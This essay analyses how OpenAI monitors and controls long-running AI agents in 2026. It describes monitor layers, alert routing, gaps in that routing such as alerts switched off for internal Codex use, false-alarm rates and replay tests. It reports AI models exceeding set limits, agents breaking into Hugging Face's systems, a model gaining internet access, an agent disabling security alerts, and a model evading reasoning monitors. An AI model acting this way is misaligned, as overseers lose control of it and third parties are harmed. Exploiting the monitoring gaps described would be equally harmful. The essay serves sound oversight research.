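A reviewer can catch the mistake at the third step only by connecting that step with the first. The agent may have had no bad intent and simply lost the instruction about originals in a compaction. Claude Code's classifier does see earlier tool calls, but it decides whether the next action may go ahead. A monitor of the whole trajectory compares the combined effect of the actions with what the user asked for. In the museum's case, the monitor would have to raise the alarm before the fourth step, while someone could still restore the originals from the trash.

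### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on July 20, describes a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. Two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that this model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous claim in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model sometimes pursued its task past limits OpenAI had set, in one case with effects outside the company. OpenAI's existing evaluations hadn't caught this behaviour, and the company paused access.

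OpenAI explains that evaluations designed for shorter work can miss what a persistent model does. If a behaviour appears only after two hours of failed attempts, no number of 30-minute tests will show it. Earlier models usually stopped at an obstacle and returned to the user, so OpenAI had less reason to test what would happen if they carried on.

Before it restored access, OpenAI made four changes. First, it turned the observed failures into new evaluations. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on these evaluations also made the model safer in actual use. These evaluations are realistic because they come from real work, but they mainly cover kinds of failure that have already happened.

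OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and it trained the model to retain them. It says the model then stayed aligned for longer, but gives no figures. This fits the evidence that agents break rules after compaction has removed them. But training a model to retain instructions can't help when it remembers an instruction and misreads it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions an agent that disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's request not to send Slack messages as covering the alerts too.

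The third change was a monitor that reads the whole run as it happens and looks for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI's earlier system for internal coding agents reviewed their work only after a session had ended (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*). In a week-long session, such a review could come days too late.

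The user's decision after a pause is harder than it sounds, because serious violations are presumably rare. Suppose 10 sessions in 10,000 contain one, and the monitor catches nine of them but also wrongly pauses 1% of the harmless sessions. That makes about 100 false alarms, so only

9 / (9 + 100) ≈ 8%

of the pauses are justified. A user who wants the work finished could soon get used to pressing "continue", as people do with approval prompts.

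OpenAI's fourth change may help with this. Users can now inspect a long session to see what the model did and where the monitor stepped in. Without such a view, a user whose session stops after nine hours would have to trust the agent or read the whole transcript.

### The replay test

OpenAI tested the new monitor by rerunning the model, with the safeguards on, in a small set of internal environments where the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and that it judged all the missed actions to be of low severity.

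OpenAI gives no detection rate, and no outside organisation checked the result. If the model misbehaved in 12 of the reruns, for example, OpenAI's wording would fit an improvement from two catches to six or from two to eleven. OpenAI also cautions that the model may not have repeated its earlier behaviour, because of randomness and imperfections in the reconstructed environments. The test is also easier than ordinary use in one respect, because OpenAI built its safeguards in response to incidents like these. The replay therefore provides little evidence about how well they would catch new kinds of failure.

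The severity ratings also call for some caution. One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on a machine. It did no damage only because it happened to time out.

By July 20, limited access had been back for several weeks, and OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. That is encouraging, but OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions there were. If there were 300, for example, the true rate of serious cases could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of sessions. OpenAI described the first version of the safeguards as deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less.

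### The pauses of August and September

In July, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were inactive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, cites this incident and early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. By then, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure environments.

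Until then, OpenAI had monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every run in which a model used tools. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. The system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. If the alert is for a likely violation of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent that takes four actions a minute could take 240 more during the two periods combined.

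OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. For the median OpenAI researcher, whose agents used $2,400 worth of tokens a day by October, monitoring would cost about $480 a day at the same prices. The actual overhead varies a lot between workloads.

Anthropic's switch to auto mode as the default, also in August, put a classifier of single actions in front of many more customers.

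On September 6, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay on the difficulty of keeping increasingly capable models aligned. According to Diario TI's *El científico jefe de OpenAI pide frenar el escalado de IA*, he argues that developers should scale up only when they have enough evidence of safety, and should pause voluntarily when they can't show that the risks are under control.

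OpenAI paused again later that month after a research model in training gained limited internet access. This time the monitors flagged the problem within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at it three minutes later. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* notes that staff could therefore investigate while the run was still going. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During that time, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences and repaired the weaknesses they found. It resumed training on October 1.

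During the pause, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to document their safety arguments before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company describes a full safety case, like those used in aviation, as an aspiration for now.

### Monitoring by the end of the year

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 29, 2026) describes four layers of monitoring. First, detectors that use little compute look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. A reviewing model then reads the recent conversation and tool use in the cases they flag, and in a random 5% of the remaining traffic in case the detectors miss unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Next, an investigating agent can read the monitored agent's entire history. For sensitive work, a last layer compares the transcript with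 network records before alerting anyone.

Reading a whole trajectory takes a lot of computing power, so the layers limit how often that happens. A slow sequence like the museum's therefore gets a full reading only if an earlier layer flags something in it as suspicious, or if it falls into the random sample and the reviewer passes it on.

Who gets an alert depends on the kind of work. The Spanish-language Diario TI's *OpenAI* gives these arrangements:

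| Activity | Who gets an alert |
|---|---|
| Frontier training | Responsible staff, at any hour |
| Other monitored internal traffic | Staff, during working hours |
| Internal use of Codex | Nobody, because alerts are switched off |
| Customers' use of tools with models above the Critical hacking threshold | Business customers, if they set it up; OpenAI's staff don't routinely review cases |

OpenAI says it doesn't run alerts around the clock because of false alarms. If an OpenAI employee leaves Codex working overnight, the agent is still monitored, but no colleague will get a call if the monitor flags it at 2 a.m. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause activity if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. For customers, the monitor can already pause a conversation by itself.

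OpenAI also replayed the July break-in with its current monitors. In the replay, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the break-in, which would have left plenty of time to intervene. But OpenAI again ran the test itself, and Diario TI points out that the company still hasn't published detection rates.

According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of OpenAI's monitoring and found that some agents' actions could escape review. They had not verified OpenAI's repairs.

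Monitoring also creates a problem for training. When OpenAI announced its August measures, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked what happens to a training attempt that the monitors flag. If the trainer discards it, the only misbehaving attempts left are those the monitor missed, and the model may learn to hide its misbehaviour. An OpenAI researcher replied that the details still needed work, as quoted by the blogger thezvi. By October OpenAI had decided to leave flagged attempts in training with their scores unchanged. This avoids directly rewarding concealment, but an attempt that succeeded by cheating can keep its high score unless the ordinary scoring detects the cheating.

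The monitors depend partly on the reasoning that models write out as they work, and that reasoning may become less informative. OpenAI reported in its November safety document, quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading such monitoring in some tests.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), the company now monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment that uses tools. It trains them without live internet access and requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. But in *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI still lists longer interactions among the areas where it is expanding its evaluations, and warns that monitors may miss misbehaviour.

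More outside checks are planned. In September Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Altman's promise. Apollo Research, one of the assessors, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

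### Learning from use, or extending runs too soon

OpenAI presents its July account as an argument for "iterative deployment": giving a few people access first, watching what happens and expanding only after fixing the problems. It argues that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, so some failures will appear only in use, and it is better to find them while few people have access and someone can stop the model. The failures that its own evaluations missed support the claim about evaluations. The argument for limiting access first is weaker, because limited access didn't keep all the effects inside the company.

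In *openai shares some alignment problems*, thezvi praises OpenAI for its candour and for pausing the model, but objects to how it resumed. The new safeguards mostly catch bad attempts, and he had hoped to read that the model now rarely makes them. He doubts that forgotten instructions were the real problem, because the model put its goal ahead of what the user plainly wanted. He writes that a developer who only patches the latest symptom is "sitting on a time bomb", but that deployment in stages can work if each failure leads the developer to the underlying cause.

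Part of this criticism comes from inside OpenAI. An employee who posts as roon called monitoring highly effective with today's models, but warned that monitors go offline like any other software and that people stop reading alerts after too many false ones. In roon's view, only aligning the model will ultimately work. OpenAI doesn't claim otherwise, since it lists alignment and security alongside monitoring. The disagreement is over whether a company that doubts a model's alignment should keep using it because monitoring and security seem good enough for now.

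Other critics want developers to go slower overall. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano says developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to stop when it matters. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee but was speaking for himself. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety. ITPro reports that he cited 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has yet tested these allegations.

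The critics have the better case on the order of events. OpenAI let staff use a model built for very long runs before it had a monitor that could pause such a run partway through, and built one only after the model failed. It then ran a hacking evaluation without its misalignment monitors. OpenAI could have found both gaps before anything failed, because by March it was already reviewing whole sessions of its coding agents, though only after they ended. OpenAI could reasonably answer that it needed real failures to tune a monitor well, which is a good argument for starting with limited access. But even a poorly tuned monitor that could pause the session would have been useful from the first day.
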